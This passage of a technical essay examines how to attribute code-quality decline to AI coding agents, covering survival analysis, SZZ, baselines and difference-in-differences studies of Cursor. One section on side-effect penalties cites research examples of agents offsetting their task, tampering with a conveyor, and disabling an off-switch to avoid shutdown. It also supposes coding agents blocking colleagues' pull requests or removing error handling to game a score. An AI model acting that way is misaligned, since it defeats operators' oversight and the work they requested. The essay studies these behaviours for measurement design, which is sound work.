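Claude averages 1.96 issues per commit, more than twice Devin's 0.87, but a team that switched from Claude to Devin would not necessarily halve its issues. Liu and colleagues suggest that usage patterns and development context may explain the differences. People may, for instance, give one assistant whole features and another small fixes.

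Language alone could produce a sizeable gap between assistants because the study uses different tools and rules for Python than for JavaScript and TypeScript. Suppose two assistants both introduce two issues per Python commit and one per TypeScript commit. If the first makes 80% of its commits in Python and the second makes 20%, the first averages 1.8 issues per commit and the second 1.2, entirely because people use them for different languages.

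An assistant's results also depend on the projects it works on and the people who review its code. Devin's commits came from only 300 repositories, so a few unusually tidy or untidy ones could shift its average. A strict reviewer who sends work back before merging it can make any assistant look better.

Differences in the size of changes can also make one agent look worse than another. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran SonarQube on Python repositories before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by five agents. The average number of new issues per pull request ranged from 0.5 for Codex to 8.3 for Cursor. But one pull request accounted for 233 of Cursor's 331 issues, and Cursor's other 39 pull requests averaged 2.5. After dividing by the number of lines changed, Cynthia and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the agents, although Cursor's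 median was still higher. They conclude that larger changes explain most of the apparent gap.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the sample included only 40 pull requests by Cursor and 15 by Claude Code, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Dividing by size can also make an agent look better for writing more code than it needs. If one agent fixes a bug in 100 lines with two issues and another takes 300 lines with four, the second has the lower density even though it left twice as many issues. An operator should measure issues per completed task as well as per line, ideally on similar tasks in the same project.

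### How long introduced issues last

The 22.7% survival figure combines issues that were only days or weeks old with issues that developers had more than nine months to fix. Suppose an agent introduced 100 issues six months ago and another 100 one month ago. In each group, 30 issues disappeared within the first month, and another 20 from the older group disappeared over the next five months. The latest revision then contains 50 old issues and 70 new ones, so 60% have survived. If the agent had introduced only the newer group, the figure would be 70%, even though its issues disappeared at the same rate.

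Survival analysis corrects for this by using each issue only for the time that someone could observe it. An issue that is still present when the data end is right-censored, meaning that its final lifetime is unknown, as *On the evolution and impact of Architectural Smells* (2022) explains. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share that survives to age t is

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ),

where the product covers each age i up to t, dᵢ is the number of issues that disappear at that age, and nᵢ is the number still present and under observation just before it. In the example, 140 of 200 issues survive the first month, a rate of 0.70. Only the 70 surviving older issues can be followed beyond that, and 50 of them last another five months, a rate of 0.71. Six-month survival is 0.70 × 0.71 = 0.50, whichever month the agent arrived.

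*Further Investigation of the Survivability of Code Technical Debt Items* (2020) used this method on SonarQube issues and kept the unresolved ones as censored observations. The method needs the date each issue disappeared. A single check of the latest revision doesn't provide that date, so the operator has to repeat the check at intervals or after each later change to the file.

The estimate also assumes that recent issues will disappear at the same rates as older ones, and the earlier version of Liu and colleagues' study gives some reason to doubt this.

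| Age of issue | Share surviving | Surviving issues per 100 commits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 3 months | 24.8% | 39.92 |
| 3–6 months | 29.3% | 41.23 |
| 6–9 months | 17.9% | 29.73 |
| Over 9 months | 19.2% | 22.20 |

If issues disappeared at the same rate in every group, the share surviving would fall steadily with age. It doesn't, so the groups probably differ in their projects, assistants or tasks, and an operator would do better to draw a separate curve for each period. Liu and colleagues read the last column as evidence that developers gradually resolve the issues, but the older commits also seem to have introduced fewer issues to begin with. Dividing the last column by the survival share implies about 116 issues per 100 commits in the oldest group and 161 in the newest, a difference that accounts for roughly half of the fall from 39.92 to 22.20.

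An issue can also disappear without anyone repairing it. Liu and colleagues count an issue as resolved if someone deletes or completely rewrites the file. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) followed lines of code in 120 TypeScript repositories and found that 45% of the 11.0 million deletions came from removing a whole file. If issues follow a similar pattern, many of those counted as resolved were deleted along with their files, not repaired.

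The operator can record repair and deletion as competing endings, but must then choose between two calculations. To find how quickly developers repair issues that still exist, the operator removes an issue from the count when its file is deleted. To find what share of all issues developers eventually repair, the operator keeps the deleted issue in the denominator as never repaired. Gurov meant to do the first kind of calculation for the removal of lines but did the second by mistake. Nearly a fifth of the lines in the sample stayed in the count for an average of 1,081 days after someone rewrote them. As a result, the protective effect of a line's length seemed to grow with the line's age, when it actually faded.

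Issues from the same commit are also likely to disappear together, so 5,000 issues provide fewer than 5,000 independent pieces of evidence. In Gurov's data, of the lines that were added in the same commit and later disappeared, two thirds also disappeared together in one commit. Nine of the fifteen effects in the model looked significant only when Gurov treated lines as independent. An operator who compares two agents across four repositories has much less evidence than the number of issues suggests.

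### Whether changed lines are a sign of bad code

Some studies measure how long an agent's lines of code last before anyone changes them, which is easier than tracking issues. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much the result depends on the method by running 88 analyses on 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests. The analyses varied choices such as whether to count each line or each pull request once.

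Lines from human-supervised agents, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human lines in more of the analyses than expected by chance. The result for Devin depended on the method. When Rahman and colleagues compared code across repositories and treated lines as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that people or agents modified Devin's lines sooner than human lines. Only 3 did when the researchers accounted for similarity within each repository, and none found a difference when they compared code only within the same repository.

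The choice of files also affected the results. Third-party copies and generated files contained 34.1% of the human lines but under 4% of the agents' lines. With these files included, 50.3% of human lines were later modified, compared with 30.1% without them, because regenerating a file changes all its lines at once.

Even a careful estimate of line survival is weak evidence of degradation. Developers change good code to add features, and they can leave bad code alone for years because they are afraid to change it. Tracking a specific issue gives the operator better evidence, if the issue matters.

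### Tracing a known fault backwards

Differential attribution starts with a change and looks for the issues it introduced. Line blame starts with a line in the current code and uses Git's "blame" command to find the last commit that changed it. This is convenient when an engineer already has a suspicious line, but that commit may not have caused the fault. If one agent writes a faulty condition and another renames a variable in it, blame points to the second agent.

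Git can ignore changes in spacing and follow lines that someone moved or copied, but any other edit gives the line a new author. Gurov found that this kind of error can be large. Half of all lines were gone within 1.3 years when moved and rewritten lines counted as dead, and within 3.0 years when they did not. According to earlier research cited by Rahman and colleagues, tracking single words and symbols finds the right commit in 94.5% to 99.2% of cases, compared with 75% to 91% for tracking whole lines.

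The SZZ algorithm uses blame to trace faults that have already been fixed. It is named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who proposed it in 2005 (*Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, 2021). *SZZ Unleashed* (2019) describes two phases. The first links bug reports to the commits that fixed the bugs. The second uses blame on the lines each fix changed to find earlier commits that touched them, then rules out those unlikely to have caused the bug.

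SZZ starts from faults that someone thought worth fixing, whereas many static analysis warnings may never matter. But SZZ depends on the fix changing the code that caused the fault. The fix in librealsense added a missing definition, and an added line has no earlier author to trace. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study of the Linux kernel, notes that SZZ also performs poorly when the fault and its fix are in different files. SZZ's filters can also discard the commit that caused the fault, for example because it reorganised code as well.

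Even the choice of method for comparing two files changes SZZ's output for 6% to 13% of bug fixes, according to research that Rahman and colleagues cite. Newer variants such as AgentSZZ, cited in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (2026), use a language-model agent to investigate the commit history. Checking any variant is difficult because researchers often have to judge which commit caused a bug in software they did not write.

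SZZ also undercounts faults from recent agents and in neglected code, since it can't trace a fault until someone has found and fixed it. For gradual degradation, the before-and-after comparison is the better main method, and SZZ can be used to check whether the agents that introduce many warnings also introduce many real bugs.

### Adding the changes up

Per-change differences in a total have a useful property. If M₀ is the number of warnings at the start and Mₖ is the number after change k, then

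Mₙ − M₀ = (M₁ − M₀) + (M₂ − M₁) + … + (Mₙ − Mₙ₋₁).

When the operator adds up the differences between the values before and after each change, every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. The operator can therefore group the differences by agent and account for the total change in the metric. In the earlier example of the repository whose warnings rose from 1,000 to 1,600, the differences add up to 600.

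| Who made the change | Introduced | Removed | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 400 | 40 | +360 |
| Agent B | 260 | 50 | +210 |
| Agent C | 90 | 150 | −60 |
| People and unknown | 150 | 60 | +90 |
| Total | 900 | 300 | +600 |

The sum is exact only if the operator measures every change to the main branch in order, uses the same tool and settings throughout, and includes new warnings on unchanged lines. Liu and colleagues' method leaves out those warnings, but the operator can list them in a separate column. The result shows what happened at each change, not each agent's causal effect.

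Ratios are much less reliable for this purpose. For example, if complex functions hold 600 of a codebase's 1,000 units of complexity mass, structural erosion is 0.60. If an agent then deletes 200 units of simple, unused code, erosion rises to 600/800 = 0.75, although nothing has become more complex and the codebase is smaller.

Successive differences in a ratio still add up to its overall change, but the amount attributed to each agent depends on what other agents did first. If complex functions hold 600 of 1,000 units of mass, adding 100 units to one of them raises erosion by 0.036. If another agent has already deleted 200 units of unused simple code, the same addition raises erosion by only 0.028. Reporting changes in complex and simple mass separately avoids this problem. The agent that deleted the code has a change of zero in complex mass and −200 in simple mass.

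*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) uses a ratio that has a similar weakness. Its measure of churn for a merged pull request is

churn = 100 × (later commits to its most-changed file within 90 days) / (lines the pull request changed).

A pull request with two later commits scores 4 if it changed 50 lines and 0.4 if it changed 500, so an agent can look more stable just by making larger changes.

Totals based on a threshold can also attribute too much degradation to an agent. Erosion counts a function's mass as complex only if its cyclomatic complexity is above 10. A 100-line function with a complexity of 10 has a mass of 100, none of which counts. If an agent adds one decision without changing the length, the mass becomes 110 and all of it counts, so the agent is held responsible for 110 units after adding 10. Tracking the mass of all functions alongside the complex total would show the actual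 increase.

Attributing duplicated code to an agent requires a convention. Suppose agent A writes a 30-line function in March, and agent B writes an identical one in June. B's change raises the number of duplicated lines from 0 to 60, since both copies count. A before-and-after comparison attributes all 60 to B. A rule that counts only changed lines attributes 30 to B and leaves A's 30 unattributed.

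Attributing the duplicate function to B, the second author, is a reasonable default because only B could have reused existing code. But A may have put the function somewhere B was unlikely to look, or made it difficult to reuse. If both agents worked at the same time on separate branches, neither could have seen the other's function, and the default attributes the duplicate to whichever agent's branch the team merged second. The operator should mark such cases as shared, because merge order doesn't reflect how either agent worked.

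## Choosing the baseline

Operators can reasonably disagree about what a metric's value should be by now, and therefore about how much of its total change counts as degradation.

In a hypothetical system, people maintained the code until one agent took over all the work. Over the agent's first six months, total cyclomatic complexity, summed across all functions, rose from 10,000 points to 14,300, while the code grew from 100,000 lines to 130,000. The agent made every change, so authorship is not in dispute. The excess complexity is the observed total minus the total expected under the baseline.

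| Baseline | Expected complexity | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | 10,000 | 4,300 |
| Prior trend of 200 points a month | 10,000 + 6 × 200 = 11,200 | 3,100 |
| Similar systems, which grew by 15% | 10,000 × 1.15 = 11,500 | 2,800 |
| Unchanged complexity per line | 130,000 × 0.1 = 13,000 | 1,300 |

The largest answer is more than three times the smallest, although all four use the same measurements.

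Using the system's starting state as the baseline is easy to defend because it requires no forecast, but it treats the complexity added by every feature the operator requested as damage.

The prior trend allows for growth that was already under way. If that growth had ranged from 100 to 300 points a month, the excess could be from 2,500 to 3,700. The shape of the trend also matters over long periods. If complexity had been compounding at 2% a month instead of rising by a flat 200 points, the six-month forecast would hardly differ (11,262 instead of 11,200), but the two-year forecast would be 16,084 instead of 14,800. Using a trend also assumes a steady amount of work. An agent that builds features twice as fast as its predecessors will show an excess even if each feature is as simple as before. If the code was already decaying under the people who maintained it, this baseline treats that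 decay as normal.

Using similar systems as the baseline accounts for events that affect all of them, such as a new version of a framework that forces its users to rewrite code. The comparison is less reliable when the systems are poorly matched, so researchers put a lot of effort into matching projects that adopt agents with projects that do not. If the baseline systems also use agents, the comparison will miss any harm common to all of them.

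### Size and intensity

The last baseline in the table, unchanged complexity per line, separates growth in the amount of code from growth in how complex each line is. Total complexity is the number of lines multiplied by complexity per line. Lines grew by a factor of 1.3 and complexity per line by a factor of 1.1, and 1.3 × 1.1 = 1.43. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln 1.30 + ln 1.10 = ln 1.43, or 0.262 + 0.095 = 0.358 after rounding.

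Size therefore accounts for 73% of the growth (about 3,150 points) and intensity for 27% (about 1,150 points). The table gives 1,300 points for intensity because an extra 0.01 points per line adds 1,000 points over the original 100,000 lines and 300 over the 30,000 additional lines. Those 300 points depend on both factors. The per-line baseline assigns them all to intensity, while the logarithmic calculation divides them between size and intensity.

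Like other measures divided by size, the per-line baseline rewards padding. Adding another 13,000 branch-free lines to existing functions would have reduced the agent's excess to zero.

Size is partly the agent's doing whenever someone could have built the same features in less code. If the operator can count features, a third factor helps to show this:

complexity = features × lines per feature × complexity per line.

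Say the system went from 50 features to 55. Features then contributed ln 1.10 = 0.095 to the growth, lines per feature 0.167, and complexity per line 0.095, so the new features account for only about a quarter of it. At an unchanged 200 points per feature, the system would have reached 11,000 points, so the excess is 3,300. This is much closer to the figure from the prior trend than to the 1,300 from the per-line baseline.

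Counting features takes judgement, since a new payment system and a new button each count as one feature. Later features may also be harder to build than early ones, and some extra lines may be tests or error handling that the operator wanted. The third factor shows where to look for bloat, but someone still has to read a sample of the code.

### Baselines from research on side effects

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, faced a similar choice when they tried to stop simulated agents from causing side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent a reward of

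r − β · d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent acts, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their main measure of distance, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where R(s; x) is close to 1 if the agent can get from s to x quickly and 0 if it can never get there. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related measure called attainable utility. It looks at how much reward the agent could still collect if it had various other goals, and penalises any change in those amounts, up or down. With either measure, someone has to choose s′.

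These penalties steer an agent before it acts, often using a simulator to predict what would happen otherwise, whereas an operator judges afterwards from a single history. The experiments also took place in tiny grid worlds designed to expose particular errors, so they show how each baseline can go wrong but not how often the errors occur in practice.

The starting-state baseline counts every change against the agent, including changes it didn't cause. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer, who eats it. Agents trained with this baseline and either measure took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change. A coding agent under a similar rule could improve its score by blocking its colleagues' pull requests.

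The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. This baseline removes the agent's reason to take the sushi, because the customer eats it in that world too. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) added this baseline to an approximate version of a related method, and interference with the sushi fell from an average of 0.64 times per episode to 0.05.

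But the inaction baseline also counts effects the agent was supposed to have. In another grid world from the 2018 paper, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays whole. Under five of the eight penalties tested with this baseline, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The researchers call this offsetting. A coding agent penalised for complexity above a no-agent forecast would have a similar reason to remove a feature's error handling once the operator had accepted the feature.

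The no-agent state also becomes harder to estimate as time passes. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) notes that when a system is very sensitive to small changes, any two histories diverge and almost every action seems to have a large effect. The paper favours comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, an idea it credits to Armstrong and Levinstein. An operator would therefore use a range of forecasts. If forecasts for a busy repository without the agent run from 10,900 to 11,900 points, an observed 11,700 is no evidence of an effect.

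Inaction can also be a low standard. Krakovna and colleagues intend the baseline to represent what happens by default, which may not be safe or desirable. Suppose an agent's job is to delete old logs, and they grow by 60 GB instead of the 100 GB they would have grown without it. Measured against inaction, the agent has reduced growth by 40 GB, even if an ordinary clean-up script would have kept the growth to 10 GB.

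Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment and takes the agent's earlier actions as given, much as comparing a system before and after a commit takes earlier commits as given. With this baseline, the agent is penalized only once for saving the vase. After that, an intact vase is the default, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it. In the 2018 vase tests, no penalty that used this baseline led to offsetting.

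Its weakness is that it can miss delayed effects. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. A moment later the vase is still intact, and by the time it hits the ground, a broken vase is the default outcome.

An example from Turner and colleagues shows how large the error can be. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the penalty depends only on its ability to stay on. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, the one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, because an agent that waited could still disable the switch at the second step. Comparing with an actual shutdown gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for future reward. With the γ of 0.996 from their experiments, the penalty is 250.

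The usual remedy is to simulate both futures until the delayed effects appear, but this only partly solves the problem. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door is left open. The agent is penalised for the vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so it has no reason to close the door. Similarly, a step-by-step record counts the creation of a test server against an agent, but not the hundred later steps at which the agent could have deleted the server and didn't. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing from the start of the episode instead.

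A baseline should discourage an agent from reversing its task but still let it clean up afterwards. Lindner and colleagues conclude that no existing baseline does both. Vika suggests a hybrid that starts a new no-action forecast each time the agent earns a reward for its task. An operator could adapt this by measuring from the start of each task until, say, a week after it closes. This would include the agent's clean-up and leave out most of what happened before the task.

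Later work still requires choosing a baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust the strength of the penalty automatically, but the method measures impact against a designated baseline action.

### Small steps and moving baselines

Judging each step separately can miss a slow accumulation, even when every effect is immediate and the measurements are perfect. If the invented system's 4,300 points arrived in 860 commits of 5 points each, a review rule that blocks any commit adding more than 50 points would block none of them.

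The mistake is to set a limit only on single steps. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a post that set out an early version of attainable utility, instead adds up the penalties for all of an agent's steps and holds the total to a budget. An agent can't lower the total by splitting an action into smaller ones, because the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third:

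|M₂ − M₀| ≤ |M₁ − M₀| + |M₂ − M₁|.

With a budget of 1,500 points for the six months, the agent in the example would have run out after 300 commits.

The scheme would need two changes to suit a codebase. The post's budget resets each period, so an agent that stays just within it can keep adding complexity for years. The total also counts removals as well as additions, so an agent that adds 100 points and then removes them has used 200. This discourages offsetting, but an operator who wants agents to tidy up should let removals restore part of the budget.

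A rolling baseline, which compares each month with the month before, has much the same weakness as a limit on single commits. If complexity grows by 1.5% a month, an alarm set at 2% never goes off. After two years, the growth is

1.015²⁴ − 1 = 43%,

as much as the invented system accumulated in six months. In fact, the alarm would stay silent for any steady growth of up to 2% a month, or 61% over two years.

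With a fixed baseline, an alarm set at 10% above the starting level would catch this drift in the seventh month. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier would also work, since the yearly growth is nearly 20%. A cumulative-sum chart, a standard tool in industrial quality control, is another option. Each month, the operator subtracts an allowance from the growth and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. With an allowance of 1% and a limit of 4%, monthly growth of 1.5% adds half a percentage point to the total each month, and the total passes the limit in the ninth month.

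Replacing agents can hide drift in the same way. If four agents work on the system in turn for six months each, and complexity grows by 1.5% a month throughout, each agent's review will show growth of about 9%, and none will look responsible for the total growth of 43%. The operator therefore needs both a baseline for each agent, set at the state it inherited, and a fixed baseline for the system.

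A fixed baseline goes out of date as the product changes. A baseline set as a ratio, such as complexity per feature, lasts longer. Anyone who has to move the baseline should record the date and the reason, and keep measuring against the old one for a few months so that the move can't hide a rise in the metric.

### The same work done by someone else

None of the four baselines in the opening table shows how much of the decline the agent could have avoided. For that, the operator has to compare the agent with someone else building the same features, as in the earlier example of the 1,600 warnings:

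avoidable decline = observed complexity − complexity after a competent alternative did the same tasks.

Competent workers get different results, so this baseline also involves a choice. Suppose five engineers each built the invented system's new features from the same starting code and ended with 12,900, 13,300, 13,600, 14,000 and 14,500 points. The agent's avoidable decline is 700 points against the middle result, 1,400 against the best and −200 against the worst, meaning that the agent did better than that engineer. When an operator is deciding whether to keep the agent, the right comparison is whoever would replace it at a price the operator would pay. The best engineer's result is more useful as a target when improving the agent's instructions.

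Repeating six months of work five times is too expensive, but an operator can use replay, in which an alternative redoes a sample of the tasks from saved states. The alternative has to deliver the same behaviour. A version with 700 fewer points that fails on unusual inputs may be simpler only because it is incomplete.

Comparing one agent with another can also hide faults they share. If both write new copies of functions that already exist, the comparison will show little avoidable duplication, even though a careful person might have avoided most of it. Shared faults are easier to spot when the comparison includes at least one human or an agent with very different instructions.

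This baseline is particularly useful for systems that need constant attention. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the agent's actions are measured against a crash, it receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, an agent that keeps a busy service running could leave behind any amount of clutter and still compare well with an outage. Lindner and colleagues suggest using expert knowledge to design a safe policy as the baseline in such cases, but warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen. An operator might get something similar with little effort by running last year's version of the agent on the same tasks.

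### Which question each baseline answers

Before seeing the results, the operator should choose a baseline that suits the decision. The answer can range from 700 to 4,300 points depending on the baseline, so an operator who chose afterward could easily pick the one that supports an existing opinion of the agent. The table applies each baseline to the invented system.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Result |
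| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | How much more complex is the system than when the agent arrived? | 4,300 points |
| Inaction | How much complexity would be absent if the agent had done nothing and nobody had taken its place? | 4,300 points, since nobody else changed the code |
| Stepwise inaction | At which changes did complexity rise? | 4,300 points, divided among the commits |
| Previous month | Is complexity rising unusually fast at the moment? | about 6% a month on average |
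| Unchanged complexity per feature | How much of the growth goes beyond what the number of features would predict? | 3,300 points |
| Prior trend | Has growth sped up since the agent arrived? | 3,100 points above the trend |
| Similar systems | Did this system grow more than others like it? | 2,800 points more |
| Unchanged complexity per line | Has the code become more complex for its size? | 1,300 points |
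| Same work by a typical alternative | How much of the decline was avoidable? | 700 points |

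## Comparing projects that adopt agents with similar projects that do not

Researchers have applied the similar-systems baseline to hundreds of real projects through a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in projects that adopted an agent and subtracts the change over the same period in projects that did not:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀),

where A is the adopters' average, C is the comparison group's average, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after adoption.

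Suppose adopters go from an average of 500 warnings to 700, while similar projects go from 450 to 540. The changes are 200 and 90, so the estimated effect of adopting agents is 110 warnings. The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a new version of the code checker that flags more patterns. It also removes any constant gap between the groups, so the adopters' 50 extra warnings at the start don't affect the estimate.

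The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that the adopters would have changed as much as the comparison group if they had not adopted. This change can be measured as a number or a percentage. Adding the comparison group's increase of 90 warnings to the adopters' 500 gives 590, while adding its 20% increase gives 600, so the estimated effect is 19% using the number and 17% using the percentage. The studies below use logarithms, so they assume equal percentage changes, and a coefficient of β means a change of 100(e^β − 1)%.

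Nobody can observe how the adopting projects would have changed without agents, so researchers check whether the two groups followed similar trends before adoption. This check can't detect a change of plan that coincides with adoption. If a team starts a large rewrite in May and installs an agent to help with it, the groups may match perfectly through April, and researchers using this method will still attribute the rewrite's complexity to the agent.

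### Matching projects and predicting what would have happened

He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, estimated the effect of adopting Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They searched GitHub for projects containing Cursor's configuration files and dated each project's adoption from the first commit that touched one of those files. They dropped projects with fewer than 10 stars, leaving 806 that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025.

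He and colleagues chose the comparison group by propensity score matching. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a project adopts the tool in a given month. They calculated it from the project's age, its activity in each of the previous six months and its earlier totals, so a growing project and a shrinking one with the same current activity could get different scores. They matched each adopter to the three non-adopters with the closest scores among projects with the same main programming language. Some non-adopters matched several adopters, which left 1,380 comparison projects. The main models used 801 adopters and 1,172 comparison projects.

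The matching was imperfect. Before adoption, the adopters averaged 1,076 pull requests and the comparison projects 266, and the adopters were about six months younger. These gaps fell within a conventional tolerance only because the projects varied so much in size. Difference-in-differences removes a constant gap between the groups, but it doesn't correct for a difference in growth if larger and younger projects also grow faster.

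Projects adopted Cursor in different months (staggered adoption), so a project that adopted in March can serve as a comparison for a January adopter until March. The older standard method, two-way fixed effects, also compares late adopters with projects that have already adopted. Suppose a tool adds 10% to complexity at first and 30% after six months. While the effect on a late adopter rises from zero to 10%, the effect on an early adopter rises from 10% to 30%. The method subtracts the early adopter's 20-point rise from the late adopter's 10-point rise and gets −10 percentage points, so a tool that increases complexity appears to reduce it.

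He and colleagues avoided this with an estimator developed by the economists Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, which has two steps:

1. Using only months in which a project had not adopted the tool, fit a model of the outcome:

   Yᵢₜ(0) = μᵢ + λₜ + Γ′Zᵢₜ + error,

   where μᵢ is the usual level of project i, λₜ is what was common to all projects in month t, and Zᵢₜ holds characteristics that change over time, such as age, contributors and lines of code, with Γ as their weights.
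2. Use the model to predict each adopter's outcome in every month after adoption, subtract the prediction from the actual value, and average the results:

   effect = (1/N) Σ (Yᵢₜ − Ŷᵢₜ(0)),

   where Ŷ is the prediction and N is the number of project-months after adoption.

If the model predicts 12,000 points of complexity for a project in March and the project has 15,000, the effect for that month is 25%. The first step leaves out every month after adoption, so the tool's effects can't distort the relationships the model learns.

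### What changed after projects adopted Cursor

The table shows He and colleagues' main estimates, followed by results from two-way fixed effects and from a third method, by Callaway and Sant'Anna. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Borusyak estimator (main result) | Two-way fixed effects | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | +18.5% | −10.5% (n.s.) |
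| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | +26.0% | −3.8% (n.s.) |
| Duplicated-line density | +7.0% (n.s.) | +1.6% (n.s.) | −0.3% (n.s.) |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +82.7% | +53.6% |
| Commits per month | +2.6% (n.s.) | +17.8% | −0.7% (n.s.) |

In the main estimates, lines added rose three- to fivefold and commits rose 55% in the first month. Both gains disappeared after two months, but warnings and complexity stayed high.

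Warnings and complexity rose further in the 379 projects where people who had edited the Cursor files made at least 80% of the commits. This supports the view that Cursor was the cause, although small teams that rely on it heavily may differ in other ways. In a sample of 195,010 warnings that He and colleagues examined from the adopting projects, naming problems increased most, by about 21 new warnings per project per month. Security warnings rose from 1.8 to 3.8, while warnings about outdated ways of calling other software fell from 17.8 to 13.4. These are before-and-after averages with no comparison group.

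The results in the last column of the table seriously challenge the main result. They come from Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, which estimates the effect separately for each month's group of adopters and then averages these estimates. They show no significant rise in warnings or complexity. He et al. suggest that many of the groups were too small to reveal an effect. This probably explains part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the 95% confidence interval for complexity under this method runs from about −23% to +20%, which doesn't overlap with the main estimate's interval. He et al. prefer the Borusyak estimator because it uses the data more efficiently and passed the check on earlier trends for every outcome, but they advise caution about the quality results.

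### What it means to control for lines of code

The two methods also treat the size of the codebase differently. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, as He and colleagues used it, adjusts only for a project's characteristics before adoption. He and colleagues' main model adjusts for lines of code in every month, including those after adoption. It therefore predicts the complexity of a project that had grown to the same size without Cursor, and the 42% is complexity beyond what size predicts.

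This matters because agents change the size of a codebase. In the previous section's invented system, complexity reached 14,300 points. On its earlier trend it would have reached 11,200, so the effect is 28% if size is free to change. A codebase of its new size at the old complexity per line would have 13,000, so the effect is 10% if size is held constant. Like the per-line baseline, the 10% figure allows for growth that the operator asked for, but it also hides padding.

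Controlling for size can also create an effect where none exists. Suppose complexity grows in proportion to code, but the model predicts that doubling the code raises complexity by only 80%. A codebase that doubles will then be 2/1.8 − 1 = 11% more complex than predicted, even if its code is no more complex per line. The risk is greater for projects that adopted Cursor because many of them grew unusually fast just afterward.

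If Cursor made codebases larger, the method that does not control for codebase size after adoption should give the larger estimate for complexity, but it gives the smaller one. Taken literally, an effect of +42% after controlling for size and −4% overall would mean that adopters' codebases ended up roughly a third smaller than they would have been without Cursor. That is hard to square with the rise in lines added, so at least one of the estimates is probably misleading. The evidence that Cursor raised complexity is suggestive, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the statistical model.

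### Whether the added complexity slows later work

He and colleagues used another model to test whether debt and output affect each other over time:

Yᵢₜ = μᵢ + λₜ + ρYᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + βDᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + Γ′Zᵢₜ + error,

where D is 1 after a project adopts Cursor and 0 before, X is the suspected cause, and ρ measures how much of last month's outcome carries over. Slow projects may accumulate debt, as well as debt slowing projects down. To separate the two, the model uses values of X from two and three months earlier to predict its current value, assuming that these older values are unrelated to the current month's disturbances.

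In this model, Cursor raised complexity by 9% and had no detectable effect on warnings. Most of the variation in both was associated with codebase size. The 9% isn't directly comparable with the 42% because it is what adoption adds in one month, given the previous month's complexity. If 60% of the excess carried over each month, it would build up to about 24%. (The paper's table and results section report the 9%, but its discussion gives the same estimate as 25%.) He and colleagues conclude that much of the rise in warnings came from faster production of code, not worse code. This is plausible, but it does not explain why warnings rose 30% in their main estimate, which controlled for lines of code.

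Higher complexity and more warnings both preceded a fall in output. The paper reports that doubling complexity reduces the lines added later by 64.5%, and that doubling warnings reduces them by 50.3%. Its coefficients, −0.718 and −0.588, actually imply reductions of 39% and 33%:

2^(−0.718) = 0.61 and 2^(−0.588) = 0.67.

The published figures are what the calculation gives with the minus signs left out.

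By the same coefficients, a 42% rise in complexity would reduce lines added by about 22%. Cursor's estimated initial boost is 184%, so complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel it. He and colleagues accept that technical debt alone probably doesn't explain why the gains vanished within two months. They suggest that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and used it less. If so, the projects may have slowed mostly because developers used the agent less, and only partly because of the debt it left in the code.

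### Projects that adopted autonomous agents

Agarwal and colleagues used the same estimator and similar matching to study agents that submit whole pull requests. They counted a project as an adopter from the month of its first agent pull request, usually in the spring or summer of 2025. They matched 401 adopters with no trace of an AI editor to 606 comparison projects, and 117 adopters that had used an AI editor before their first agent pull request to 73 comparison projects.

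| Outcome | No AI editor (401 projects) | Earlier AI editor (117 projects) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive complexity | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +17.7% | +19.0% (n.s.) |
| Duplicated-line density | +7.9% (n.s.) | −0.9% (n.s.) |
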